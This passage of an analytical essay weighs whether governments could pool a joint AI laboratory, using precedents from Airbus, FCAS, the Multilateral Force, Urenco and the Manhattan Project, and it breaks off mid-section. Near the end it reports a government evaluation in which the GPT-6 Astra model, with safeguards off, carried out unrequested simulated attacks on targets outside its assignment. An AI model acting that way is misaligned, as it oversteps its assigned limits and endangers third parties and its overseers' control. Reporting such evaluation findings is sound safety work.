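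The 1969 agreement had no procedure for leaving, and the consortium's legal form made it very hard to dissolve. Ville thinks this helped Airbus to survive the mid-1970s, when it sold few aircraft and had many critics. He also credits the rule that kept governments out of technical decisions. The governments did retain a say over the choice of engine, and they disagreed, with France favouring Pratt & Whitney and Germany Rolls-Royce. Both eventually accepted General Electric, which Airbus had chosen.

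Airlines could compare the finished aircraft with its competitors before buying. They could measure its fuel consumption, and aviation authorities certified that it was safe. The partners therefore had a price and a sales figure that none of them could easily dispute. But Hawker Siddeley could deliver a wing without teaching anyone how to design one, so much of the technology stayed private even though the aircraft was sold openly, contrary to the sceptic's second premise.

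### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, had far more prestige than the A300. In 1956, British officials were already discussing supersonic aircraft as a way to raise national prestige, according to *Perfidious Albion?*. The two governments signed a treaty in November 1962 committing them to build one. Wooden mock-ups were ready by late 1963, and sixteen airlines soon ordered 75 aircraft.

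Concorde was fast and beautiful, but it cost too much to develop and fly. Only Air France and British Airways, the national carriers of the two partner countries, bought it, and they flew 14 between them. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, but the lack of competition did not help Concorde's sales.

Concorde did work as a way of sharing credit. Britain and France both still claim it, and neither loses much by the other's claim. It is less clear that the credit held the project together. Harold Wilson's government tried hard to get out in the 1960s but found that the treaty left it no way to cancel. It had other reasons to stay, since a quarter of a million jobs were said to depend on Concorde, and it hoped working with France would help Britain join the European Economic Community.

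The engineers who designed Airbus learned a great deal from Concorde, including much of what they knew about cockpits and flight controls. Ville insists that there would have been no Airbus without it. Concorde's organisation served mainly as a warning, because officials in both countries had to agree on the choice of equipment. People also remembered its finances, and its prestige had not made Margaret Thatcher's government any keener to pay for another joint airliner. In the early 1980s, according to The Aviation Historian, the future of the A320 depended on convincing her that it would not be "another Concorde".

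### Eurofighter and Rafale

Joint fighters involve many of the same countries and companies as Airbus, but for fighters the governments are customers as well as investors. In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain planned to build one together, but France left in August 1985.

The dispute was about operational needs and design leadership. France wanted a fairly light aircraft, designed under Dassault's lead, that could fly from its carriers and sell well abroad. Britain and West Germany wanted a heavier one, mainly for air defence, and would not accept a French lead. Dassault was already building a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986 and became the Rafale. The French navy now flies Rafales from its carrier, and the air force has a version that carries nuclear missiles.

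The four remaining countries built the Eurofighter. They founded a joint company to manage it and divided the production work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. The initial shares were 33% each for Britain and West Germany, 21% for Italy and 13% for Spain. Progress was slow and the partners quarrelled. After the Cold War the German government looked for a cheaper aircraft, then stayed in the programme but cut its order, so the partners had to renegotiate the shares. The Eurofighter first flew in 1994 and entered service in 2003.

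Countries that build fighters together have long argued over export rights. Each makes parts that the others need, so each can obstruct a sale it dislikes. Germany held up a British plan to sell more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for years, until it dropped its objection in January 2024. Airliner sales seldom cause such disputes, and France has no such partners to consult when it sells a Rafale.

### The end of the FCAS fighter

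In 2017 France and Germany tried again with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which Spain joined in 2019. It was to include a new fighter, drones to accompany it and a network, called the "combat cloud", to connect them with other forces. The fighter was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040. Estimates of the programme's cost reached €100 billion.

The governments cancelled the joint fighter in the summer of 2026. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told President Emmanuel Macron on 6 June that they should give it up, and the news became public two days later, according to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*. By then they had committed about €3.4 billion without building a demonstrator that could fly. In July Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and engine would stop, while the combat cloud and some other parts would continue.

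The longest dispute was over design leadership. Dassault was to lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud. Dagens PS's *Tyskland och Spanien förhandlar om stridsflyg* reports that each country was to have a third of the work on the aircraft. But Dassault was supposed to lead a project in which Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries, Germany and Spain. Dassault demanded effective control, and Airbus refused to accept a smaller role in decisions.

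The companies also quarrelled over technology and revenue. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* cites a report by the German broadcaster ZDF that Dassault had refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. Dassault believed it could develop a whole fighter by itself, so it had more to lose by sharing what it knew.

Operational needs are the most contested explanation. In February 2026 Merz said that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and that Germany currently did not. Macron's office replied that the three countries' needs had not changed and had included French nuclear deterrence from the start. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) reports both statements. If Macron's office was right, Germany had accepted the difference for more than eight years, and it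 became decisive only once the companies could not agree.

The participants still disagree about who was responsible for FCAS's collapse. The French Dispatch, an opinionated newsletter, accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing the break while blaming France. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the companies were at fault, not the governments. But he conceded that there had initially been too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. This account serves his interests, but it fits a project whose model Macron had displayed at the Élysée in 2023 beside Merz's predecessor, Olaf Scholz.

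France is now developing its own fighter. Germany's plans were still open in mid-November, when *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) described its search for partners as turbulent. Pistorius does not think German industry could build a fighter alone, and he expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to 24 Chasa's *Германия иска алтернатива до март 2027 г. на прекратената програма за изтребители*. Germany could join Britain, Italy and Japan in the Global Combat Air Programme, or start a new project led by Airbus, perhaps with Spain and the Swedish manufacturer Saab. Shephard Media's *Germany could secure greater influence through sixth-generation fighter partnership* suggests that the Swedish and Spanish option would give Germany more control over requirements, technology and workshare.

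### How much military use explains

Military use cannot be the whole explanation, because four governments built the Eurofighter together. Before that, France and West Germany had shared a military transport, the Transall, on which German firms learned to build the kind of fuselage they later made for Airbus. Airbus is the favourite civilian precedent for pooling, but the idea of putting a joint company in charge of it came partly from Ziegler's experience with two other joint military aircraft, the Atlantic patrol aircraft and the Anglo-French Jaguar.

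A better predictor in these cases is whether a government thought it could do well without its partners. France left one joint fighter project and left or lost a second, and both times a French company could build a complete fighter. Britain left Airbus, a civilian project, when it had an American order for its engines and the prospect of building its own airliner. West Germany had no comparable alternative in 1969 and was the most persistent of the three founders. Germany has now lost one partner and is looking for others.

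How a project is led may matter too. Airbus and the Eurofighter each had a joint company in charge, whereas one national firm led the most important part of FCAS. But this is a small sample, and Dassault was at the centre of both French breakups, so a different French manufacturer might have compromised.

Military use still made agreement harder. Airlines also disagreed about the first Airbus, and in 1965 Lufthansa wanted a smaller aircraft than Air France did. But an airline that disliked the compromise could buy from Boeing, and Airbus could later offer longer and shorter versions. France's need for a nuclear-capable carrier aircraft comes from its defence policy, and commercial arguments could not change it. The same policy explains why successive French governments kept Dassault able to build fighters without foreign help. So some of the apparent effect of a good outside option is an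 indirect effect of military value.

### A joint AI project with something to divide

If Airbus is the model, the sceptic cannot conclude that governments will refuse to pool AI just because they want wealth from it. The sceptic must also show that the gains from AI are hard to divide, or that an agreement about them would be hard to enforce. But Airbus doesn't support the claim that shared credit attracts governments, because credit was a minor part of what its members received.

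The members of a joint AI laboratory could divide some of its gains, such as data centres, research groups and supply contracts. They could also repay government advances from the fees customers pay to use the model. Those fees would be about as easy to count as aircraft deliveries. Customers could test the model against its competitors without learning how the laboratory had trained it.

An agreement to share an AI laboratory would be harder to enforce than the Airbus agreement, because a country that left with a copy of the trained model would have the whole product, at least until a better one appeared. A country that left Airbus with its wing factory could make only part of an airliner. The AI partners would need another way to keep one another in the agreement, and access to computing power is the obvious candidate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes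 a project led by the United States with its allies, in which access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part. A member that left could still take the model but might struggle to train the next one without those chips.

That would suit a project that included the United States. A European laboratory that bought its chips from American companies could not easily cut off a member that left, so it would have to rely more on contracts and joint liability, as Airbus did. It would also need enough revenue to divide, which is doubtful if the leading developer takes most of the market. Airbus could begin as a small competitor to Boeing because airlines were willing to buy a good aircraft from a newcomer.

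## Sharing technology that has military value: nuclear forces and uranium enrichment

Western governments tried at least four times between the late 1950s and the 1970s to share nuclear technology, which they should have been least willing to share if military value prevents pooling. They planned a jointly crewed fleet armed with nuclear missiles, founded an atomic energy community, and set up two companies to enrich uranium. The fleet was never formed, but one of the companies still pays its owners a dividend.

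### The Multilateral Force

By the early 1960s the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could reach American cities, and western European governments wondered whether the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend them. Britain had its own nuclear weapons, and France had tested one in 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to produce any, but its allies feared that it would build them anyway, possibly with French help. According to the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a history based on Dutch cabinet minutes, the United States hoped that a Multilateral Force would give its allies a role in nuclear affairs and keep them from building their own bombs.

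NATO members would have owned the fleet together, and sailors from several countries would have crewed each ship. The Press' newspaper report *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (1965) gives the planned size as 25 ships with eight Polaris missiles each. The allies could not have fired any of those 200 missiles without American consent. West Germany would therefore have gained a recognised place in a nuclear force without being able to use a nuclear weapon on its own. This is the closest precedent for offering a government status without control.

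President Kennedy doubted that anyone would want it. In February 1963 he told his advisers that the British did not support the plan, the French were clearly against it and the Italians had no deep interest. He thought the Germans might also lose interest "once they realized how little they were getting for their money". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a once-secret record of the meeting, shows that he still refused to give up the American veto.

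Walt Rostow, one of the advisers, replied that control was not an urgent question for the Germans. They distrusted the British, the French and the Italians, and wanted an arrangement that would tie the United States to them. When Kennedy asked why they needed anything new if they trusted Washington so much, Rostow said that they wanted "first-class citizenship", and that a part in a nuclear force would symbolise it. Livingston Merchant, the diplomat about to present the plan in Europe, thought the Germans would pay a lot for it. His working estimate was $1.8 billion for eight submarines and slightly more for 25 surface ships.

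The British government was less convinced that a symbol would be enough. In talks with the Americans in late 1964, Denis Healey, the defence secretary, said the force's main purpose was to satisfy the Germans. But Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, argued that equality with the Germans depended on control, not on who crewed the ships, according to records held by the National Security Archive.

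The Dutch cabinet had a similar argument about what the force was for. The foreign ministry listed six advantages, all political, such as binding the United States more closely to Europe and isolating France. The defence minister, Piet de Jong, called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", because the western allies already had more nuclear weapons than they needed and the money would have to come from conventional forces. A finance ministry would probably raise the same objection to a joint AI laboratory if the laboratory's main purpose were recognition.

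Mixed crews were workable. In mid-1964 the American destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* began an eighteen-month trial with sailors from seven NATO countries. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, judges the trial a considerable success but also finds long-term disadvantages in crewing a ship that way. The Americans supplied 10 officers and 164 sailors, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *On board the U.S. Navy guided missile destroyer Claude V Ricketts (1960)*, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey.

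The politics went less well. In June 1964 President Johnson and the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, agreed to try to have a treaty ready for signature by the end of the year, according to the notes to *Memorandum von Grewe* (1964), a West German diplomatic paper. But President de Gaulle wanted an independent French force and saw the plan as a threat to western European cohesion. By October he was also threatening to end France's participation in the European Economic Community over a dispute about grain prices. The Dutch prime minister worried that founding the fleet would alienate France further.

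On 17 December 1964, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), Johnson ordered his officials not to press any ally for a binding agreement. He also repeated that the United States must consent to any firing. The United States would reconsider this only if the major European nations achieved full political unity, with a central authority able to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Johnson saw three main advantages in an agreement: it would lead Britain out of strategic deterrence, reduce the danger of a separate German nuclear programme and promote collective defence. He wanted pooling to remove his allies' alternatives to it, much as some proposals for a joint AI laboratory would.

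The allies eventually settled for a committee. In 1965 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that defense ministers discuss nuclear planning together, and in December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group. The group gave the allies information and some influence over plans, but no missiles. West Germany kept asking for more, and in March 1968 President Johnson approved separate consultation arrangements to satisfy it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Introduction* to the American documents of those years.

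West Germany is a poor fit for the idea that governments will not pay for status without control. Erhard was still asking for a share in the weapons themselves in December 1965, a year after Johnson had stopped pressing for an agreement. Kennedy may have been right that the Germans would lose interest once they saw the bill, but the plan collapsed before anyone could find out. France, which was building its own nuclear force, opposed the plan most firmly, and Britain, which also had one, preferred to stay out. Pooling appealed most to the government with the poorest alternative, as it had in the aircraft projects.

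Other governments also worried about West Germany's status. Marga Klompé, a Dutch minister, objected that the plan would simply give the Germans access to nuclear weapons, and the American secretary of state asked the Dutch foreign minister to assure the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that it would not. If a joint project raises one member's status, its neighbours may see that as a drawback.

### Euratom and the French bomb

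Governments found it much easier to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping their weapons programmes separate. In December 1953, for example, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, describes the initiative as partly an attempt to improve America's image while the country built up its arsenal. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 secret technical reports and fully declassified about a third. The American pledge of nuclear material eventually grew from 100 to 40,000 kilograms without slowing the production of bombs, so the United States earned prestige by sharing material it could easily spare.

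Euratom, founded by six western European governments in 1957, drew a similar line. Its members pooled some of their research, built joint laboratories, accepted common inspections of civilian nuclear material, and gave a joint agency rights over the supply of nuclear fuel. But the treaty exempted material intended for defence from inspection. French governments had insisted on freedom to develop a bomb, and France tested its first one less than three years after signing.

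Each government in Euratom kept its own atomic energy authority, which held most of the money and made the important decisions. France wanted a joint plant to enrich uranium, but its partners could buy enriched uranium cheaply from the United States. France then built a plant by itself, mainly for its weapons. In the 1960s the members also preferred to develop their own reactors, and Euratom's joint research programme shrank.

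Euratom's members got some credit for European unity, but they also got shared laboratories, a better position for dealing with American suppliers, and inspections that reassured them about one another. West Germany also got a respectable way back into nuclear energy. Euratom still inspects civilian nuclear material. Its history shows that a joint organisation can operate alongside a member's secret military programme, but may do little to replace national programmes. The European Future AI Initiative could develop in the same way.

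### Urenco

Urenco's founders went further and shared a secret technology, the gas centrifuge, that could help make a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium that is about 3–5% uranium-235, and bombs generally use about 90%. A centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas fast enough that the heavier atoms move outwards. Engineers connect many centrifuges in series, and they can rearrange the machines that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material instead.

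Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s. According to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, they agreed on principles for working together in November 1968 and on a joint company, Urenco, the following March. Each was to build a pilot plant, though the German one was placed in the Netherlands for political reasons. The three governments signed a treaty at Almelo in March 1970. A separate agreement of the same day, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1970), required each to protect the others' secrets at least as carefully as its own.

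The treaty (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971) gives each country the right to an equal stake. Its most important provision for the AI question bars members from exploiting centrifuges commercially except through the joint enterprise. A member that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the enterprise, and may go ahead alone only if the enterprise has not accepted within four months. The three governments gave up their separate commercial projects, which is more than Airbus or Euratom ever required of members, and the members of a joint AI laboratory would have to do the same.

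A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work. It decides whether to transfer information or equipment to other countries, approves the sites of major plants and settles questions about secrecy. All its decisions must be unanimous. Merchant had considered a unanimity rule for the Multilateral Force too, but the United States could have vetoed any use of that fleet and would still have had thousands of nuclear weapons of its own. No Urenco partner had a similar advantage in centrifuges, so the three vetoes were worth about the same.

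In return, the members got a reliable supply of fuel. The enterprise must do its best to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity. If money is short, it must still fill an order when the customer's own country provides the missing finance. In the preamble, the governments gave as their main reason that Europe would need much more enriched uranium for its power stations, and they also mentioned technological cooperation and economic integration. They may also have cared about recognition, but few people outside the nuclear industry have heard of Urenco.

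The partners also promised not to help any country without nuclear weapons, specifically including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. The enterprise may not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and inspectors from Euratom and other bodies check that the members keep their promises. A member may leave after ten years with a year's notice, but its duties to protect secrets and prevent the spread of weapons continue until the partners agree on replacements.

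More than fifty years later, Urenco has plants in the three founding countries and the United States. The British government, the Dutch government and German utilities each own a third of the company, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. Urenco's *Interim Financial Statements* (2026) reports orders worth €27.3 billion, extending into the 2040s, and a dividend of €150 million for 2025. The company attributes some of the new demand to the electricity needs of AI data centres. The Almelo plant's capacity should grow by almost a third by 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026).

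Urenco is the strongest counterexample to the sceptic's second premise, since its technology was secret and had military value. The sceptic can reply that none of the partners wanted the joint company for its weapons programme. Britain already had the bomb, and the other two had decided not to build one. They agreed to share machines that could make bomb material on condition that nobody used the company to make it. But a sceptic who gives this reply concedes that partners can pool secret dual-use technology if they can agree on a use and check that everyone keeps to it.

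### How the centrifuge designs leaked

The partners protected their secrets well enough to keep the company going, but they did not stop the technology from spreading. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He spoke German and Dutch, and in 1974 he helped translate secret German centrifuge documents at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

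Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network meanwhile sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He admitted this on television in 2004.

Pooling made the leak worse because it let a contractor's employee in the Netherlands see German designs. Each partner's secrets depended on the others' security. In a joint AI project, a model would likewise be only as secure as the least careful member or contractor with access to it.

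However, the leak did Urenco little commercial harm, because its customers were paying for enriched uranium and Pakistan did not become a competitor. It mainly harmed countries that then faced more nuclear weapons, including many that had never shared in Urenco's profits. Even with the drawings and the list of suppliers, Khan still had to build the machines, and Pakistan needed several years and a large, secret purchasing operation to enrich uranium in quantity.

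### Eurodif and Iran

France organized the second enrichment company, Eurodif, differently. It founded the company in 1973 with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, and built a plant in southern France that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method that uses a lot of electricity. The partners helped pay for the plant and received some of the enriched uranium, but France supplied the technology and kept it secret from them.

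Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% share in 1975 through a joint company with France. The Shah's government, which was planning many nuclear power stations, also lent France $1 billion towards the plant. In return it was to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium.

After the revolution of 1979, the new Iranian government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It demanded its loan back, and Iran and France fought over the money for more than a decade. When Iran later revived its nuclear plans and asked for its share of the enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. Under a 1991 settlement, Iran got its loan back with interest and remained an indirect shareholder, but had no right to the enriched uranium.

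Iran was partly responsible for the breakdown, since it had abandoned the power stations that were meant to use the fuel. The other foreign partners kept receiving enriched uranium, so a minority share in a foreign plant had some value, but that value depended on good relations with the host country. Iran could recover money through negotiation and legal claims, but it had no way to force delivery of uranium from a plant in France.

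Iranian officials have since cited Iran's exclusion from Eurodif's enriched uranium as a reason to enrich their own instead of depending on foreign suppliers. That explanation is convenient for a government accused of wanting a bomb, but it may be sincere. The centrifuges that Iran later installed at Natanz to do this descended from the Urenco designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

A government that helped pay for a joint AI laboratory could end up in Iran's position if another country hosted the computers and controlled access to the model. The host could suspend access overnight. The partner would still own shares, and historians might still credit its contribution, but its hospitals and armed forces could not use the model. Almelo offers better protection because each founding government has a veto, the company must supply customers in all three countries, and each country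 has a plant on its own territory.

France eventually adopted the rival technology, Urenco's jointly owned centrifuge process. The three Urenco governments and France agreed on how the French nuclear company Areva could use it in a treaty that came into force in July 2006 (published by the Laka Foundation). Eurodif had been larger and more visibly French than Urenco, but a centrifuge plant replaced its plant, which closed in 2012.

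### Where the comparison with AI fails

Urenco's example suggests that governments can pool a strategic technology, but AI models differ from centrifuges in ways that affect the bargain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary, notes that AI has a wider range of uses, that access to it is hard to restrict, and that its strategic value varies with performance. The commentary is about stopping the spread of AI, but these differences also matter for sharing it.

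A difference in how easily compliance can be checked weakens the case for copying Urenco. Nuclear technology has two main uses, and inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, so the partners could allow fuel and forbid bomb material. No similar measurement exists for a general-purpose model. The members of a joint AI laboratory could agree to ban particular military uses, but they would have much more trouble checking that everyone complied.

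Copying is a bigger problem for AI than for enrichment. Khan left with drawings, and the long delay before they led to a working copy protected Urenco's business. A stolen model would be a finished product, which the thief could use to compete with its owners almost at once. But copying would help a partner in Iran's position. If every member held its own copy from the start, no host could withhold the current model, although each extra copy could also leak.

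The partners might be able to restrict computing power, as they could restrict enriched uranium. AI Frontiers argues that chips are a poor substitute, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a good counterargument. The controlled nuclear goods it considers each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. So chips may be easier to control than centrifuge parts for now, even if the software is harder to control than either.

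The third difference has mixed effects. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, which is why West Germany's neighbours were so nervous about a fleet whose missiles it could not fire. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like engines or electricity, because a better version is worth more but an older one is still useful. If so, a partner's access to a joint model should cause less alarm than German access to missiles did. But governments also have less reason to join, because they can get something useful by building, downloading or renting a modest model. AI Frontiers allows that a future superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead. If it did, other governments would have much stronger reasons to fear being left out, but the leader would also have more to lose by sharing.

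## Secrecy and public credit

A joint AI laboratory that guarded its models as closely as Urenco guards its centrifuge designs would have to keep much of its work secret. Governments have won enormous prestige from secret programmes, so this secrecy may not rule out pooled prestige, although people cannot admire an achievement they have never heard of.

### From a result to prestige

A government earns prestige in four steps. Its scientists or engineers achieve a result, outsiders find out about it, they credit it to that government, and an audience whose opinion matters to the government is impressed. CERN makes this easy by publishing its results with a list of the institutes that took part.

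Secrecy mainly threatens visibility and attribution, but a government can hide how it did something without hiding that it did it. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket was a military secret, and the authorities did not name its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, until after his death in 1966. But radio amateurs in many countries could pick up the satellite's signal, and the Soviet Union got the credit. A result may also become public even if the government does not announce it. The Soviet government kept quiet about its first atomic test in August 1949, but American aircraft detected the fallout and President Truman told the world.

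Hiding the result itself means losing more public credit. British codebreakers used Colossus, an early electronic computer, from 1944, and the government kept it secret until the 1970s. The American ENIAC, which the US Army showed to the press in 1946, became famous as the first electronic computer. Britain began to receive some of the credit about thirty years later.

Korolev's anonymity points to a problem for joint projects. The world credited the Soviet Union because it had launched the satellite, and outsiders could not tell who had done what inside the programme. If several countries work together in secret, the one that announces the result will probably get most of the recognition. The others can correct this only by disclosing what they contributed, which the project's rules may forbid.

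### Britain in the Manhattan Project

Britain had an atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, before it joined the American one. Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943, for reasons that supporters of a joint AI laboratory would recognise. Pooling their "brains and resources" would let the two countries finish sooner and avoid the waste of building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic.

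Britain got substantial rights. Neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. But neither government could tell a third party anything about the project without the other's permission. Churchill also let the US president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war, because the United States was paying for most of the production.

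The agreement set different levels of access. Committee members and their immediate advisers shared everything, and scientists working on the same part of the research shared fully with each other. For the design, construction and operation of the large plants, the committee would approve arrangements for sharing information case by case.

Britain's part in developing the bomb became partly public. When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he said that Britain and the United States had pooled their scientific knowledge. Clement Attlee, who had just succeeded Churchill, released a longer account, prepared by Churchill, of the British work.

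The agreement itself stayed secret, even from people who would later decide what it was worth. Churchill had refused to tell the ministers in charge of the armed services about the bomb. The historian Peter Hennessy writes in *The Nuclear Certificate* that no British cabinet or cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions before Attlee's government. On 4 July 1945 a British representative in Washington formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, and very few people in either country knew that the Americans had needed this consent. The US administration did not tell Congress about the agreement either.

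French scientists lost more. Three of them brought heavy water to Britain when France fell in 1940 and worked with British colleagues on the research that led to civilian reactors. After the Quebec Agreement, Britain could not pass information to France without American approval, despite its promises to the French. A British official who negotiated with Washington for years and later chaired the UK's atomic energy authority called this "very embarrassing" in the WGBH interview *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*.

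### How Britain lost access

In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's internal State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, explains why little came of it. American members of the committee pointed out that the new UN Charter might oblige the governments to register a revised agreement, and they worried about how publicity would affect the UN's talks on international control. When the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead, the Americans said they would have to report those too. The partnership had depended on secrecy during the war, which made it hard to renew in peacetime.

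Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to American information because it had voluntarily given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science and did not oblige the United States to help with plants. The Quebec Agreement had drawn a similar line. Britain's strongest claim was to the research, but it needed the plant designs to make a bomb quickly.

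Congress then turned American reluctance into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act. The act barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also restricted all data on making atomic weapons and fissionable material. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

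It is uncertain whether senators would have made an exception for Britain had they known about its wartime rights. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online encyclopaedia article and therefore fairly weak evidence, quotes McMahon as telling Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no act if the Senate had seen the agreement. The official in the WGBH interview was "very doubtful". He remembered many Americans, particularly in Congress, believing that atomic energy was an American secret they could keep. His explanation seems more likely to me than McMahon's, which the senator could offer without risk six years later.

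Britain's uranium strengthened its bargaining position more than its scientific contribution did. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States decided to reopen negotiations, largely to get at this stockpile. Under the arrangement of January 1948, the Americans received most of the ore, and Britain received information in nine areas, within the limits of American law. Arneson notes that the arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which had given Britain the right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

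Attlee tried to recover something like that right in December 1950, when MPs feared that the United States would use atomic weapons in Korea. He flew to Washington, where he and Truman agreed in private not to use the bomb without consulting each other. American officials expected trouble in Congress, so the two sides agreed on vaguer wording. According to the WGBH interview, this let Attlee tell the Commons that he was satisfied and Truman tell Congress that he had given no real assurances. The agreement gave Britain the public standing of a partner but did not restore the veto it had held secretly in 1945.

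### Bevin and the Union Jack

Ernest Bevin, Attlee's foreign secretary, supposedly said of the bomb, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The remark is often quoted as proof that Britain wanted the bomb for prestige, but it is poorly sourced. Hennessy found no trace of it in the records of GEN 75, the secret committee of ministers that met in October 1946. Historians know it from Sir Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser at the meeting, who repeated it in a BBC *Timewatch* documentary on 29 September 1982, almost 36 years later.

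Perrin may have remembered the substance correctly even if the wording is unreliable. Ministers were inclined to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive until Bevin arrived late. They then approved it, and in January 1947 a smaller group of ministers decided to make a bomb. In Perrin's account, Bevin also complained about how the American secretary of state had just talked to him, and said he didn't want any successor to be talked to that way. Bevin's audience was therefore a single foreign government. Michael Quinlan, a former head of the Ministry of Defence who introduced the same collection of documents as Hennessy, finds prestige among the British motives, but "not in a shallow showy sense". Britain wanted other countries to keep taking it seriously.

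When a single country runs a project, there is also no doubt about who gets the credit. Attlee's government hid the £100 million cost of Britain's atomic bomb project from Parliament so well that Churchill was amazed when he returned to office in 1951. But once Britain tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952, everyone knew it was British.

The test did not restore American cooperation, which resumed only in 1958. Quinlan links the change to later British tests in the Pacific, which had shown technical competence. According to the WGBH interview, when the two countries compared their work, the Americans learned that British basic science had kept up and was ahead in places, although British engineering was "miles behind". Other reasons given in the interview are that officials had declassified a great deal, the Soviet Union was making progress, and the allies already cooperated on everything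 else in NATO. Even so, Britain seems to have gained more influence from its own weapons, which came years after America's, than from its share in the first ones. This counts against expecting a share of the credit to replace a national project.

### Restricted AI models in 2026

AI developers usually hide their methods and advertise their results, much as the Soviet space programme did. In 2026 they also restricted access to some of their strongest systems. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI began a wider release but reserved the full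 cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

A developer that says its model is too dangerous to release is also boasting about it, so outsiders have good reason to want independent evidence, and evaluators can supply some. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, meaning the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

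Before OpenAI released Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. OpenAI probably didn't want this publicity, but the finding comes from a government body with no model to sell. A joint laboratory could likewise use evaluators to prove what it had built without letting the public use it.

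### Credit from an unreleased model

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The manuscripts include work on the Riemann zeta function and a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of mathematical objects, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

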